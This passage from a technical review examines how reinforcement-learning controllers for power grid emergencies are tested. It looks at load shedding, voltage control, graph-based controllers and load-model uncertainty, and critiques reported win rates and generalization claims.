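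The same paper includes a test on a 300-bus network. Training used nine fault buses, and the 170 test scenarios combined 34 fault buses with five durations. The learned controller outperformed the relays in 168 scenarios (98.82%). The relays were easy to beat, though. In more than half of the scenarios they scored over 10,000 points less than the learned controller, which means they failed to restore the voltage and incurred the large failure penalty. The comparison with MPC is more informative. The learned controller earned similar rewards with 0.72 seconds of computation, while MPC took 63 seconds for an eight-second event.

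Huang and colleagues also trained a controller with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, and it failed in 3 of the 170 scenarios. They do not report how many scenarios the PARS controller failed in.

### Adding a safety constraint

A controller can outperform the relays and still fail to meet the voltage standard. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Load Shedding of Power Systems*, Vu, Mukherjee and colleagues (2020) used augmented random search to train a controller on the same three fault buses of the 39-bus network, but with longer faults of 0.15 and 0.28 seconds. When they tested it on one of the training scenarios, a 0.15-second fault at bus 4, three of the four monitored voltages did not reach 0.9 per unit within 0.5 seconds, and two of them also did not reach 0.95 per unit within 1.5 seconds.

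Vu and colleagues trained a second controller with a safety constraint. Its training maximizes the expected value of

r + λ f

where r is the usual reward, f is a safety function that becomes negative when any voltage leaves its permitted band, and λ is a weight. Between 0.5 and 1.5 seconds after the fault clears, for instance, f = 0.3² − max (Vᵢ − 1.2)². This is zero or positive only if every voltage lies between 0.9 and 1.5 per unit. After each training iteration, the algorithm doubles λ if any simulated fault violated the constraint and halves it otherwise, so safety gains weight for as long as violations continue.

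The constrained controller met the standard after the fault at bus 4. It also did better than the standard controller after a fault at bus 7, which was absent from training, but that comparison consists only of voltage curves for this one fault. The scenario was only slightly new, because the fault's duration had appeared in training and bus 7 is one of the buses where the controller measures voltage and sheds load. The standard controller had already failed on a fault it was trained on, so its weaker result at bus 7 may have little to do with generalization.

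A follow-up study, *Barrier Function-based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Control of Power Systems* (Vu, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2021), used the same unseen fault. It replaces the constraint with a barrier function, subtracting a multiple of Σ 1/(Vᵢ − b)² from the reward, where b is the lowest permitted voltage. Vu and colleagues argue that voltages will almost surely stay within bounds because the penalty grows without limit as a voltage approaches b.

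The argument has a gap because the voltage limit, b, rises in jumps. When the limit rises from 0.8 to 0.9 at the half-second mark, a voltage of 0.85 becomes a violation without having come close to either limit. With a limit of 0.9, the barrier penalty is also the same at 0.8, which violates the limit, as at 1.0, which doesn't. The barrier therefore doesn't rule out violations even for the faults used in training, much less for new ones.

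### Tests that count stable grids

Some studies report whether the grid survived, which is easier to interpret than a win rate. Huang and colleagues trained their controller for the two-area network's 400-megawatt braking resistor on faults at one bus. These faults lasted 0.581 to 0.585 seconds, a range that spans the 0.583-second limit without the brake. The 220 tests covered faults at all ten buses, lasting 0.3 to 0.7 seconds, with changes of up to 180 megawatts in each load and up to 100 megawatts in the flow between the two areas. The generators stayed synchronized in every test.

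The paper does not report in how many of the 220 tests the grid would have stayed stable without the brake. If the 0.583-second limit applied everywhere and the fault durations were spread evenly, only about 64 of the tests (29%) would have needed the brake. The true number depends on how the limit varies with fault location and load. In the two tests the paper illustrates, an older learning method that stores its values in a table also kept the grid stable, although it used the brake for longer. Success in all 220 tests is therefore less impressive than it sounds, but it is still good evidence that training at one fault location can be enough when the action is simple and the network is small.

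Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues (2026), in *Federated Physics-Grounded Reinforcement Learning for Distributed Stability Control in Smart Grids*, gave each of the ten generators in the 39-bus network its own policy and a storage system that can absorb or inject power. The policies trained on five faults, each of which also led to the loss of a line. The tests covered these five faults and three unseen ones, at three durations each, and the grid stabilized in all 24 trials. Stabilization took an average of 9.5 seconds after the unseen faults and 13.4 seconds after the trained ones. A conventional centralized controller took 41 seconds after the unseen faults and 45 seconds after the trained ones, so the two sets were about equally difficult, and the learned policies show no sign of a generalization gap.

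Only nine of those trials involved unseen faults, and all the durations were within the training range. Each policy also received the frequency deviations of the two generators most strongly coupled to its own, and the researchers recalculated these pairings from the post-fault network for every fault. A real control system would have to identify the lost line before it could do the same, so this information might not be available in an emergency. The load-shedding controllers do not need to identify the lost line.

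The same group had earlier trained neural networks to imitate a centralized controller. These networks reproduced its actions with low error on stored data but could not stabilize the grid after unseen faults when every generator relied on its own network. Al-Refai and colleagues conclude that accurate offline imitation does not ensure good control, which is why they switched to reinforcement learning.

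Other studies deal with frequency, which falls when generation suddenly drops below load. In *Multi-objective deep reinforcement learning for frequency emergency control*, Lai, Zhou and Chen (2026) trained a controller on the 39-bus network to adjust generator output and shed load in stages. In their case studies, frequency never fell below 59.58 hertz and returned to 59.91 hertz within 40 seconds. They report that the controller also works without retraining for unseen fault locations and for loads between 90 and 110% of the base case. This range is half as wide as in the 2019 tests.

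*Data-driven Under Frequency Load Shedding Using Reinforcement Learning* (Justin and Paternain, 2024) describes a controller for a 68-bus network. The controller sheds load in up to four steps, until a classifier predicts that frequency would stay within limits after every fault on a fixed list. The lower limit is 59.5 hertz. In tests on 100 operating conditions that were initially unsafe, the controller at best made 92.2% of them safe. The test conditions came from the same distribution as the training conditions and involved the same faults, so even the best result left about 8% of cases unsafe without any extrapolation.

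Justin and Paternain also varied the weight given to safety in training. Raising it from 1 to 20 increased the share of conditions made safe in full simulations from 77% to 92%, but the controller shed nearly a third more load. A win rate based on total reward would combine these two effects into one number.

*Implementing Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Grid Voltage Control in Real-World Power Systems* (2024) reports that a controller corrected the voltage violations in all 5,000 tests on a model of New England's grid. But the tests covered only ten new contingencies, so many of the tests must have been variations on the same event.

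### A new disturbance on the Nordic grid

*Deep Reinforcement Learning for Long-Term Voltage Stability Control* (Hagmar, Le and Eriksson, 2022) studies a slower emergency, long-term voltage instability, which develops over minutes. In one of the simulations, the grid collapses after about 330 seconds without intervention. The controller acts every five seconds on Nordic32, a standard test network. It reduces consumption at two buses by calling on energy storage and on customers who have agreed to use less power. The baseline is a simple rule that disconnects 100 megawatts whenever any transmission voltage is below 0.9 per unit.

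Training covered the loss of any one of four lines or two generators, while each load varied between 95 and 105% of its normal value. Hagmar and colleagues then ran three sets of 100 tests. The first repeated the training conditions, the second widened the load range to 90–110%, and the third introduced the loss of an untrained line. Both the learned controller and the rule stabilized the grid in all 300 tests, with these average results:

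| Test set | Reward, learned controller | Reward, rule | Load cut, learned controller | Load cut, rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As in training | −42.2 | −70.2 | 190 MW | 452 MW |
| Wider load range | −41.2 | −82.9 | 192 MW | 535 MW |
| Untrained line loss | −18.3 | −21.3 | 123 MW | 138 MW |

The rule's total penalty was 66% larger than the controller's in the first set, 101% larger in the second and 16% larger in the third. These percentages are a poor measure of how well the controller generalizes. The controller's lead grew in the second set because the rule did worse, while the controller's reward hardly changed. The lead shrank in the third set, but the new disturbance was much milder. The rule disconnected only 138 megawatts on average, so even a perfect controller could not have saved much.

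The generalization gap is no more helpful here. Subtracting the reward for the new line loss from the reward under training conditions gives −42.2 − (−18.3) = −23.9. The gap is negative mostly because the new disturbance is milder, so it doesn't show that the controller handles unseen disturbances better than trained ones. A fairer test would compare the controller with a second one trained on the new line loss. If both received a reward of about −18, the first would have lost little by not training on that disturbance.

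The rule also had to wait for voltage to fall and then cut load in 100-megawatt blocks, while the learned controller could act immediately and cut smaller amounts. The learned controller would probably keep some of its advantage over a well-designed fixed rule with the same freedom.

### The Texas test

The Texas study separated training from testing more strictly. Huang and colleagues trained on 140 fault buses and 100 power flow cases, then tested on all 56,000 combinations of 280 other fault buses and 200 other power flow cases. The controller receives 726 measurements and can shed load at 258 buses in and around Houston, Dallas, Austin and San Antonio.

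According to the abstract, the controller outperformed rule-based control in 99.7% of the test scenarios. The introduction and conclusion repeat this number. The results section gives a lower one:

| | Training | Held-out |
|---|---|---|
| Scenarios | 14,000 | 56,000 |
| No shedding needed | 2,687 | 18,962 |
| Controller shed load anyway | 0 | 48 |
| Shedding needed | 11,313 | 37,038 |
| Win rate over UVLS relays | 99.74% of all 14,000 | 94.147% of the 37,038 |

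The controller's win rate on held-out scenarios was 94.147%, so the relays did better in about 2,170 of the 37,038 scenarios, or one in 17. The 99.7% in the abstract is a different figure. It matches both the win rate in training and the share of held-out scenarios needing no shedding in which the controller correctly did nothing (99.75%), and the paper does not explain which of the two it refers to.

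The two win rates have different denominators because the training rate includes scenarios that needed no shedding. A win rate of 99.74% over 14,000 scenarios implies about 36 losses. If all of these occurred in the 11,313 scenarios that needed shedding, the training win rate for those would be 99.68%. The drop to 94.15% would then be 5.5 percentage points, and the loss rate would be about 18 times as high as in training.

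If every correct decision to do nothing also counts as a success, the 18,914 such scenarios and the 34,870 wins make 53,784 successes out of 56,000, or 96.0%. The gap remains with either denominator, and neither calculation gives 99.7% for the held-out scenarios.

The drop occurred even though the test was mostly interpolation. The training buses were spread over the whole grid, so many test buses were probably near one. The test power flow cases appear to come from the same two summer months as the training cases, and the dynamic model was the same. Shedding was needed in 66% of test scenarios, compared with 81% of training scenarios, so the test set was not obviously harder.

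The fault buses and power flow cases changed together, so the results cannot show which change caused the drop. Testing the 140 training buses with the 200 new power flow cases, and separately the 280 new buses with the 100 training cases, would separate the two effects. Each set of tests would take 28,000 simulations, half as many as the team's test.

The paper also doesn't report where the losses occurred. They may be scattered across the grid, or they could come from just 11 of the 280 buses if the relays did better there in all 200 power flow cases. If they are concentrated at a few buses, engineers could retrain the controller for those locations or leave them to the relays. Huang and colleagues attribute the losses to a small number of "extreme (or corner) cases" that still require backup control, but they don't show that the scenarios were extreme, and one in 17 is a lot for corner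 cases.

The 48 unnecessary interventions were only 0.25% of the 18,962 scenarios that needed no shedding, but this error could matter more in service than in the test because most real faults clear quickly and need no shedding. If only one fault in 1,000 required load shedding and the test rates held, 100,000 faults would include 100 serious ones. The controller would do worse than the relays in about 6 of those and disconnect customers unnecessarily after about 250 of the other 99,900. Very mild faults may trigger fewer mistakes than the ones in the test, so the real number of unnecessary disconnections could be much lower. The problem did not show up in training, where none of the 2,687 scenarios that needed no shedding had an unnecessary intervention, although about seven would have at the test rate.

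The abstract also states that the controller reduced load shedding by 26% on average, but the results section does not show how the team calculated this. It describes two scenarios. The controller shed about 1,700 megawatts in one and 1,300 in the other, compared with about 2,200 and 1,750 for the relays. The relays still missed the voltage standard in both scenarios because they acted later and in less suitable places.

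### Failures and their severity

A loss to the relays can be trivial or disastrous. If the relays scored −1,500 in a hypothetical case, a controller that scored −1,520 may have shed a few megawatts too many, while one that scored −12,000 probably left part of the grid without adequate voltage, yet each would count as one loss. A win does not imply recovery either, so we can't tell from the Texas results how many of the 37,038 grids failed to recover under the learned controller. The number could be zero, or it could be higher than the 2,170 in which the relays did better.

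The paper shows how the reward differences are distributed, which gives some idea of the size of the losses. A grid operator would also need to know the share of scenarios in which voltage met the standard and how bad the worst scenarios were. An average can hide rare failures, so one option is to also report the average result for the worst 1% of scenarios that need shedding, or about 370 scenarios in the Texas test.

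Sorting the results by severity would show whether performance declines gradually or collapses beyond some point. The Texas team already had critical clearing times from choosing its training faults. It could have grouped the held-out scenarios by how far the fault duration exceeded the critical clearing time and reported a recovery rate for each group. Even a rough ranking would help show whether the losses really were corner cases.

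## What happens when the network itself has changed?

In most of the tests described so far, the grid has the same lines after the fault as before it. In practice, protection usually clears a short circuit on a line by disconnecting that line, so the controller must act on a network that has just lost a line. Routine maintenance also takes lines out of service. In the 2019 load-shedding tests of Huang and colleagues, faults clear by themselves and no line trips, so the 92% win rate is no evidence about how the controller handles a changed network. Hagmar and colleagues and Al-Refai and colleagues did remove lines, but only a handful of the outages were new to their controllers.

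### Why a lost line is harder to handle than a higher load

The voltages in a grid obey the equation

Y V = I

where V lists the bus voltages, I lists the currents that generators and loads inject, and the admittance matrix Y describes the lines. Zhang and Yue (2024), in *Multi-Agent Graph-Attention Deep Reinforcement Learning for Post-Contingency Grid Emergency Voltage Control*, use a version of this equation as the network half of their grid model. A higher load changes I, while a lost line changes Y. An outage alters only four entries of Y, but the voltages depend on the inverse of Y, where it generally alters every entry. Those entries determine how strongly a change in load at one bus affects the voltage at another. After an outage, every control action therefore has a somewhat different effect on every voltage.

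In a small invented network, bus 1 is a strong source that stays at 1.0 per unit, and buses 2 and 3 supply loads. Three identical lines connect the three pairs of buses. To keep the arithmetic simple, ignore phase angles, let each load draw a constant current, and let the voltage drop along a line equal 0.1 times its current. The controller measures 0.92 at bus 2 and 0.88 at bus 3, and must raise bus 3 to 0.90 by shedding load there. Two different grids produce exactly these measurements:

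| | All lines in service | Line 1–3 out |
|---|---|---|
| Voltage at bus 2 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Voltage at bus 3 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Load at bus 2 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Load at bus 3 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| Voltage rise at bus 3 per unit of load shed there | 0.067 | 0.200 |
| Voltage rise at bus 2 per unit of load shed at bus 3 | 0.033 | 0.100 |
| Shedding needed at bus 3 | 0.3 (19% of its load) | 0.1 (25% of its load) |

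With line 1–3 out, a light load produces the same low voltage that a heavy load produces on the intact grid. A controller that receives only voltages and the fraction of load still connected gets the same inputs in both cases, so it must give the same order. Shedding 20% at bus 3 brings the voltage to 0.901 on the intact grid but only to 0.896 with the line out. Shedding 25% works in both cases, but on the intact grid it disconnects a third more load than necessary.

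A change in load level is milder. If the loads in the intact network grow, both voltages fall, but each unit of shedding still raises bus 3 by 0.067. (In a real grid with motors, the effect of shedding also varies with load.)

The controller gets indirect evidence of the outage after it acts. The first 20% load cut raises the voltage at bus 3 by 0.021 in the intact grid and by 0.016 in the grid with the outage. A policy that receives several past snapshots could use this difference to correct its next action, if its training included such outages. With the load measured in megawatts, a policy trained on such outages could distinguish the two cases before the first cut.

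### How a graph neural network uses the topology

Designers could add the status of every line to the controller's inputs. In an ordinary, fully connected neural network, this helps mainly with lines that were out during some of the training. If a line was in service in every training episode, its status never varied, so the controller could not learn how to respond to an outage of that line.

A graph neural network instead treats buses as nodes and lines as edges, and applies the same weights at every bus. *Graph-Based Topological Embedding and Deep Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Voltage Control* (2025), by a team at Wuhan University of Technology, uses a common type called a graph convolutional network. Each bus starts with a list of features, here its 20 most recent voltages. An adjacency matrix A contains a 1 for every pair of buses that a line connects and a 0 for every other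 pair. One layer of the network then computes

H′ = σ(D^(−1/2) (A + I) D^(−1/2) H W)

H holds the current features of all buses, one row per bus, and H′ holds the new ones. Adding the identity matrix I includes each bus's own features in its update. D is a diagonal matrix whose entry dᵢ is the number of neighbors of bus i plus one. For each bus i, the layer adds up the features of the bus and its neighbors, giving bus j a weight of 1/√(dᵢdⱼ). It then multiplies the sum by W, the weights learned in training, and σ sets negative values to zero.

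In the three-bus example, let the only feature be the voltage shortfall below 1.0, which is 0 at bus 1, 0.08 at bus 2 and 0.12 at bus 3, and let W equal 1. With all lines in service, every bus has two neighbors, so each dᵢ is 3 and the new value at bus 3 is (0 + 0.08 + 0.12)/3 = 0.067. With line 1–3 out, bus 3 has one neighbor and bus 2 has two, so d₃ is 2, d₂ is 3 and the new value at bus 3 is 0.12/2 + 0.08/√6 = 0.093. The layer's output differs even though the measured voltages are the same, so later layers can produce different amounts of shedding.

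A second layer repeats the calculation on the new values, which brings in information from buses two lines away. With 20 features in and 128 out, the first layer has 20 × 128 = 2,560 weights, whether the grid has three buses or 3,000. When a line trips, A changes and W stays the same. The neural network can therefore apply what it learned from an outage in one part of the grid to a similar outage elsewhere.

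Whether the whole controller can run on a different grid depends on its final layers. The Wuhan team joins the outputs of all 39 buses into one list of 39 × 128 = 4,992 numbers and passes it to fully connected layers, whose weights are tied to particular buses. So their controller can run with a line missing but not with a bus added. A design that computes each bus's action from that bus's own features, using shared weights, would avoid this limit.

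The adjacency matrix is also a crude description of a grid. It treats strong and weak lines alike, and if two parallel circuits connect the same buses, losing one doesn't change A. The survey *Graph Reinforcement Learning for Power Grids* (2024) considers it particularly promising to use engineering knowledge to define edge weights and identify critical connections. Finally, A has to be up to date. Operators know about a maintenance outage hours in advance, but when a line trips during the emergency, its new status helps the controller only if it arrives within a fraction of a second.

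### Load-shedding tests on new topologies

In *Graph Convolutional Neural Networks for Optimal Load Shedding under Line Contingency*, Kim, Kim and colleagues trained a graph network on solved examples to predict how much load to shed when a line trips, so that other lines do not overload. Hossain, Huang and Huang (2021) applied a graph convolutional network to learned emergency control in *Graph Convolutional Network-Based Topology Embedded Deep Reinforcement Learning for Voltage Stability Control*. They combined it with a refined version of the learning algorithm from the 2019 study and tested the controller on the 39-bus network with changes in topology. The controller converged better in training and controlled voltage better than a fully connected network.

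*An emergency control strategy for undervoltage load shedding of power system* (Pei, Yang and colleagues, 2023) uses GraphSAGE, a graph network that samples and combines the features of neighboring nodes. The paper reports more economical and reliable load shedding on modified 39-bus and 300-bus networks, including on topologies that were not in the training data.

The Wuhan team trained its controller on the 39-bus network in four configurations, one with every line in service and three with a single line out. The faults were short circuits at three buses. Any missing line was out before the fault, and the fault cleared by itself, so the tests represent a fault during maintenance, not one that removes a line.

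The test combined faults at all 39 buses with 20 topologies, for 780 scenarios, of which 476 needed load shedding. The graph controller earned more reward than a fully connected controller trained with the same algorithm in 91.78% of those 476. The fully connected controller also received the adjacency matrix, as a long list of zeros and ones, so both had the same information about the topology, and the graph controller's advantage came from how it processed that information. The graph controller's extra computation time was negligible, at 0.78 milliseconds per decision compared with 0.74.

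If the 20 topologies are all different, at least 16 were new. The team does not report results for trained and new topologies separately, so the generalization gap is unknown. It cannot be inferred from the win rate, because the fully connected controller may also have deteriorated. The fault buses changed too, so part of the advantage may be unrelated to topology.

The team compared the controllers with relays in only one scenario, a 0.1-second fault at bus 26 with 1% noise added to the measurements. The graph controller scored −1,518.6 and the fully connected one −1,831.3, while the relays failed to restore the voltage within four seconds of the fault clearing.

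Graph-based controllers are not always tested on a changed network. Zhang and Yue gave each of six areas of a 68-bus network its own graph-based controller and tested them in 1,000 scenarios. They varied the load from 90 to 110% of the base case and changed the fault's type, location and duration, but they do not list line outages among the variations. Their controllers learned in fewer episodes and earned more reward than the alternatives. This supports using graph networks to make training more efficient, but it does not show how well the controllers handle a new topology.

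### Where graph models lose accuracy

*Graph Reinforcement Learning for Power Grids* concludes that graph-based controllers adapt to changed topologies better than fully connected ones, and that their performance does not drop significantly when grid elements are deleted. In *Meta-Learning-based Power System Security Assessment under Topology Changes*, however, Yamashita and Yu write that real grids have too many possible topologies to train on them all, and that graph models often become less accurate on topologies that were rare or absent in training.

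The number of possible outages supports their first point. The 39-bus network has 46 lines and transformers, so it has 46 possible single outages and 1,035 double ones. The Wuhan controller trained on three of the single outages. Shared weights help when a new outage resembles one of those three, but some outages, such as losing the only strong connection to a region, have no close counterpart among them.

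*Topology-Aware Graph Reinforcement Learning for Energy Storage Systems Optimal Dispatch* (2026) describes one way a graph layer can fail. The study's task, scheduling batteries in local distribution networks, is slower than emergency control. One of its graph layers combines information from all buses up to k lines away. If operators move two connections within the same branch, many buses have different neighbors within that range, and the patterns the layer learned no longer match. Even so, accuracy in most of the rewired networks stayed close to that on the original networks, 75% for 34 buses and 55% for 69 buses. The rewiring never added or removed buses, and the study calls these changes moderate.

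Giving the controller more information about the shape of the network may help. Jacob, Poddar and colleagues (2026), in *Topology-Aware Reinforcement Learning over Graphs for Resilient Power Distribution Networks*, added features from persistent homology, a mathematical method that records which connected pieces and loops of a network persist across scales. Their controller rewires a 123-bus distribution network and sheds load after storms or cyberattacks. In 300 outage scenarios, it earned 9 to 18% more reward and had 6 to 8% fewer voltage violations than a graph controller without these features. This kind of outage management allows more time to act than a transmission fault, which requires a response within seconds.

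In cascading failures, the topology changes repeatedly during a single event. *Adaptive Line Switching for Cascade Mitigation in Power Systems* (2026) trains graph-based controllers to switch lines during a cascade, on test systems including 57-bus and 118-bus networks. On all three performance measures, a controller trained with PPO beat one that used a similar graph network but a different learning algorithm. This comparison shows the value of the algorithm, but it doesn't measure what the graph contributes because both controllers use graphs.

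### Adapting to a new topology with a few examples

Yamashita and Yu propose meta-learning, which trains a model so that it can adapt quickly to a new task. Here each topology is a task. The model starts from shared weights θ and takes a small training step on topology i:

θᵢ′ = θ − α ∇Lᵢ(θ)

Lᵢ is the prediction error on a few examples from that topology, and α is the step size. The algorithm then measures the error of the adapted weights θᵢ′ on other examples from the same topology and adjusts θ to reduce the total of these errors across topologies. Meta-learning thus optimizes the weights for performance after a few adaptation steps, whereas ordinary training optimizes their average performance without adaptation.

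Yamashita and Yu tested this on a 14-bus network with three topologies: the full network, one without a particular transformer, and one without a particular line. Their graph model predicts which of six ranges the frequency will fall into after a generator trips, but it does not control anything. They trained on two topologies, tested on the third, and repeated this for all three combinations. The table gives the F1 score, which balances missed cases against false alarms and is 1 for perfect predictions.

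| Held-out topology | Ordinary training, no new examples | Ordinary training, 30 new examples | Meta-learning, 30 new examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full network | 0.871 | 0.893 | 0.910 |
| Transformer removed | 0.714 | 0.816 | 0.832 |
| Line removed | 0.751 | 0.842 | 0.898 |

Meta-learning improved the score by an average of 0.101 over ordinary training without new examples. About 0.072 of this came from having 30 examples of the new topology, and meta-learning added the other 0.030. The improvement from so few examples suggests that the original model lacked something specific to the new topology. Yamashita and Yu give no scores for topologies used in training, so we can't tell how much accuracy the original model lost on the new one.

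The 30 examples come from dynamic simulations of the new topology. Control centers that run such simulations refresh them every few minutes, which is fast enough for a maintenance outage but not for a line that tripped two seconds ago. The method also used a different number of adaptation steps for the transformer case than for the other two, and finding good settings for a new topology could require more examples. To adapt an emergency controller this way, designers would have to replace the prediction error with the reward from simulated emergencies. Huang, Chen and colleagues did this in 2021 for new operating conditions, adapting a short vector of extra inputs and keeping the policy's weights fixed.

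### Training on the worst simultaneous outages

Operators normally plan for the loss of any one component, a standard called the N-1 criterion. Losing K components at once is an N-K contingency. Some researchers search for the worst N-K contingencies and train controllers on them. *Robust Defense Against Extreme Grid Events Using Dual-Policy Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) does this by training a graph-based controller against a learned opponent.

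Mazaheri Khamaneh, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Defense Against Coordinated Cyber-Physical Attacks*, use optimization to find the worst attack. Their method has three levels:

1. An optimal power flow calculation finds the cheapest generation schedule that meets demand and respects the grid's limits.
2. A second optimization finds the attack that does the most damage to that schedule, measured by cost and by violations of voltage and line limits. An attack of intensity yᵢ, between 0 and 1, reduces a generator's output from pᵢ to pᵢ(1 − yᵢ). The intensities may add up to at most K, which is 4 in the tests.
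3. A learned policy controls batteries to bring the grid back within its limits at low cost.

The policy trains on the worst attack for each operating state, not on an average over random attacks. Early in training, the program replaces each action the policy proposes with the nearest one that satisfies all constraints. It gradually mixes in the original proposals and uses them unchanged in the second half of training, so the finished policy needs no correction step.

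In tests on networks of 30 and 57 buses, the policy satisfied every constraint in all 500 scenarios and took 0.21 milliseconds per decision. (The description of the setup lists 5,000 unseen scenarios instead of 500.) Its cost differed from that of an optimal power flow benchmark by an average of 5.2% on the smaller network and 2.04% on the larger.

No line trips in these tests, despite the term N-K. The attacks reduce generator output and leave the admittance matrix unchanged. The policy is a fully connected network that receives the voltage magnitude, voltage angle and power injection at every bus. These inputs could indirectly reveal a lost line, because the same injections would then produce different voltages and angles. But no line was out during training, so the policy could not have learned how to respond.

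The method also models only steady states. For each step of a 24-hour period, it solves the power flow equations for the steady state that the grid would eventually reach. It has no differential equations for generators or motors, so it cannot represent a stalled air conditioner, a loss of synchronism, or a voltage that recovers too slowly. If every constraint is satisfied, an acceptable steady state exists after the batteries respond, but the grid could still collapse before reaching it.

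The search for the worst attack is also narrow. Attackers can target only generators at buses with batteries, and there are five such buses on the 30-bus network and four on the 57-bus network. If each of these buses has one generator, a limit of four lets the attacker disable every possible target on the larger network. The second level also chooses the attack before the batteries respond. An attack that does slightly less damage at first could be worse in the end if it hits a place where the batteries can't help, and the policy would not train on it.

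Applying the same three levels to line outages would require a dynamic simulator and a policy that takes the network topology as input. The search would also be much slower, because each candidate outage would need a full simulation instead of one power flow calculation.

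## What if the real loads differ from the simulated ones?

Operators can look up which lines are in service, but not how many air conditioners are running behind a substation or at what voltage their motors will stall. A simulator needs a value for each, and a learned controller trains on whatever values its designers enter.

### The composite load model

A single bus in a transmission model may stand for thousands of homes and businesses. The most detailed standard description of them in North America is the composite load model, which the Western Electricity Coordinating Council (WECC) developed. It puts a transformer and a simplified feeder between the bus and the customers, then divides the load into six parts:

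- three-phase compressor motors in commercial cooling and refrigeration (motor A)
- fan motors, which have more inertia (motor B)
- pump motors (motor C)
- single-phase compressor motors in household air conditioners (motor D)
- electronics, which draw more current as voltage falls in order to keep their power constant
- static load, such as heaters with a constant impedance, whose power falls with the square of the voltage

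*An Analysis of the Sensitivity of WECC Grid Planning Models to Assumptions* (Tenza and Ghiocel, 2016) gives an example load mix of 16.7% motor A, 13.5% motor B, 6.1% motor C, 11.3% motor D and 17.3% electronics, which leaves about 35% static load. The full model has more than 130 parameters.

Two parameters, the stall voltage and the stall time, determine when an air conditioner stalls. According to *Diffusion Model-based Parameter Estimation in Dynamic Power Systems* (2024), motor D stalls once its voltage has stayed below the stall voltage for the length of the stall time. It then behaves like a fixed impedance and draws far more power. In an example from NERC's *Dynamic Load Modeling* (2016), stalling multiplies active power by about 4 and reactive power by about 10. If voltage recovers far enough, a set fraction of the motors restart. Thermal protection disconnects the others, which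 takes about 5 to 15 seconds according to *PMU based Monitoring and Mitigation of Delayed Voltage Recovery using Admittances* (2018).

Tenza and Ghiocel ran more than 21,000 simulations on the planning models of four western utilities, varying the load parameters to see which ones mattered. They started from a stall voltage of 0.5 per unit and a stall time of 0.033 seconds (two cycles). A higher stall voltage or a larger share of air conditioners made delayed voltage recovery more common, and a longer stall time made it less common. Lowering the stall voltage to 0.3 per unit halved the number of delayed recoveries.

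Nobody knows these numbers precisely for a given substation. Engineers estimate the shares from customer surveys, using conversion rules that NERC says are based more on engineering judgment than on rigorous research. The shares also change with the weather. Demand on a residential feeder can double between a 75°F day and a 103°F day, mostly because of air conditioning, which makes up 40 to 60% of the summer peak on such feeders. Heat also raises the stall voltage because the compressors work harder.

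The 2019 load-shedding controller of Huang and colleagues was trained on a much simpler load mix. Half of the load was air conditioners, and the other half was constant impedance, with no fans, pumps or electronics.

### How a small change in the load creates an emergency

A simple invented example shows how sensitive the outcome can be. A strong source at 1.0 per unit feeds a substation through a reactance of 0.05. The substation's load is one unit of power, and a share m of it is air conditioners. If they all stall, they would draw 5m units of reactive power at full voltage. Ignoring the rest of the load, the voltage after the fault is

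V = 1 / (1 + 0.05 × 5m)

Suppose a fault holds the voltage at 0.52 for 0.05 seconds, longer than the stall time of 0.033 seconds. The voltage has to return to 0.95.

| Air-conditioner share | Stall voltage | Do the motors stall? | Voltage after the fault | Shedding needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.50 | No | Near 1.0 | None |
| 30% | 0.50 | No | Near 1.0 | None |
| 20% | 0.55 | Yes | 0.952 | None |
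| 30% | 0.55 | Yes | 0.930 | 30% of the load |

With a 30% share of air conditioners, raising their stall voltage by a tenth turns a fault that needs no action into one that requires shedding almost a third of the load. Raising the share from 20% to 30% has the same effect if the stall voltage is already at the higher value. A controller receives the same measurements before the fault in all four combinations of share and stall voltage.

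A controller that responds to measured voltage can still act on the 0.930 reading after the fault clears. But it cannot measure whether the stalled motors are about to restart, which determines whether load shedding is necessary.

Real motors also stall less uniformly than in this example. Devices under the same substation do not all stall or trip at the same time, and *A Reference Implementation of WECC Composite Load Model in Matlab and GridPACK* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2017) lists this among the known weaknesses of the composite load model. It also says the air-conditioner model suits only older reciprocating compressors, although new units increasingly have scroll compressors or electronic drives. Two of the researchers later worked on the 2019 controller. *Development of Reduced Feeder and Load Models* (2025) divides the feeder into three segments that can each stall or keep running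 independently, which gives eight possible outcomes instead of two.

Whether a motor stalls can even depend on the exact moment of the fault. In simulations that NERC describes, a motor stalled if the voltage dropped as the alternating-current wave crossed zero, but kept running if the same drop occurred at the wave's peak. Standard grid simulators do not represent individual waves, so no choice of parameters can fully reproduce this effect.

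### The 2019 comparison with MPC

Huang and colleagues tested their 2019 controller on a change in motor behavior. Half of the 960 test scenarios kept the motor parameters from training, and the other half had a stall voltage and stall time that were both 10% higher. The MPC controller still planned with the original values.

| | Original parameters | Stall parameters 10% higher |
|---|---|---|
| Scenarios that needed load shedding | 229 | 233 |
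| Learned controller's win rate over MPC | 57.22% | 90.56% |

Huang and colleagues conclude that the learned controller is more robust to modeling errors than MPC because it is "model-free", while MPC depends on an accurate model. Their results support the claim about MPC better than the claim about the learned controller.

As in the Nordic tests, a controller's lead can grow because the method it is compared with gets worse. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the learned controller's typical reward falls from −1,000 to −1,300 when the motors change, while MPC's falls from −1,010 to −1,600. The learned controller would beat MPC more often and by a wider margin, even though its performance had dropped by 30%. The paper does not report the learned controller's average reward separately for the two sets, so the size of any such drop is unknown.

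UVLS relays would have been a better baseline because they do not use a grid model, which could be wrong. But the paper reports the 92% win rate over relays only for both sets combined.

The changed parameters were also a mild test. Tenza and Ghiocel's results imply that a higher stall voltage and a longer stall time have opposite effects on recovery, so the effects of raising both may partly cancel out. The number of scenarios that needed shedding rose only from 229 to 233 out of 480. Raising the stall voltage while shortening the stall time would have been a harder test.

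A lower score than the learned controller's does not mean that MPC failed. In the one scenario the paper describes in detail, MPC scored −1,548 and the learned controller −1,272. MPC kept voltages slightly higher and lost mainly because it shed about 41 megawatts more load. Some operators might accept the extra shedding for a larger safety margin. A practical MPC controller could also update its motor parameters from measurements or plan for a range of values, but the test included neither option.

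A "model-free" learning algorithm does not use the grid's equations directly, but the simulator that generates every training episode does, so a wrong stall voltage still affects the policy through its training data. The learned controller may tolerate such errors well because it keeps reacting to new measurements, but showing this would require comparing its own results before and after the load parameters change.

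The much larger Texas study cannot settle the matter, because it used one dynamic model throughout.

### Training on many possible loads

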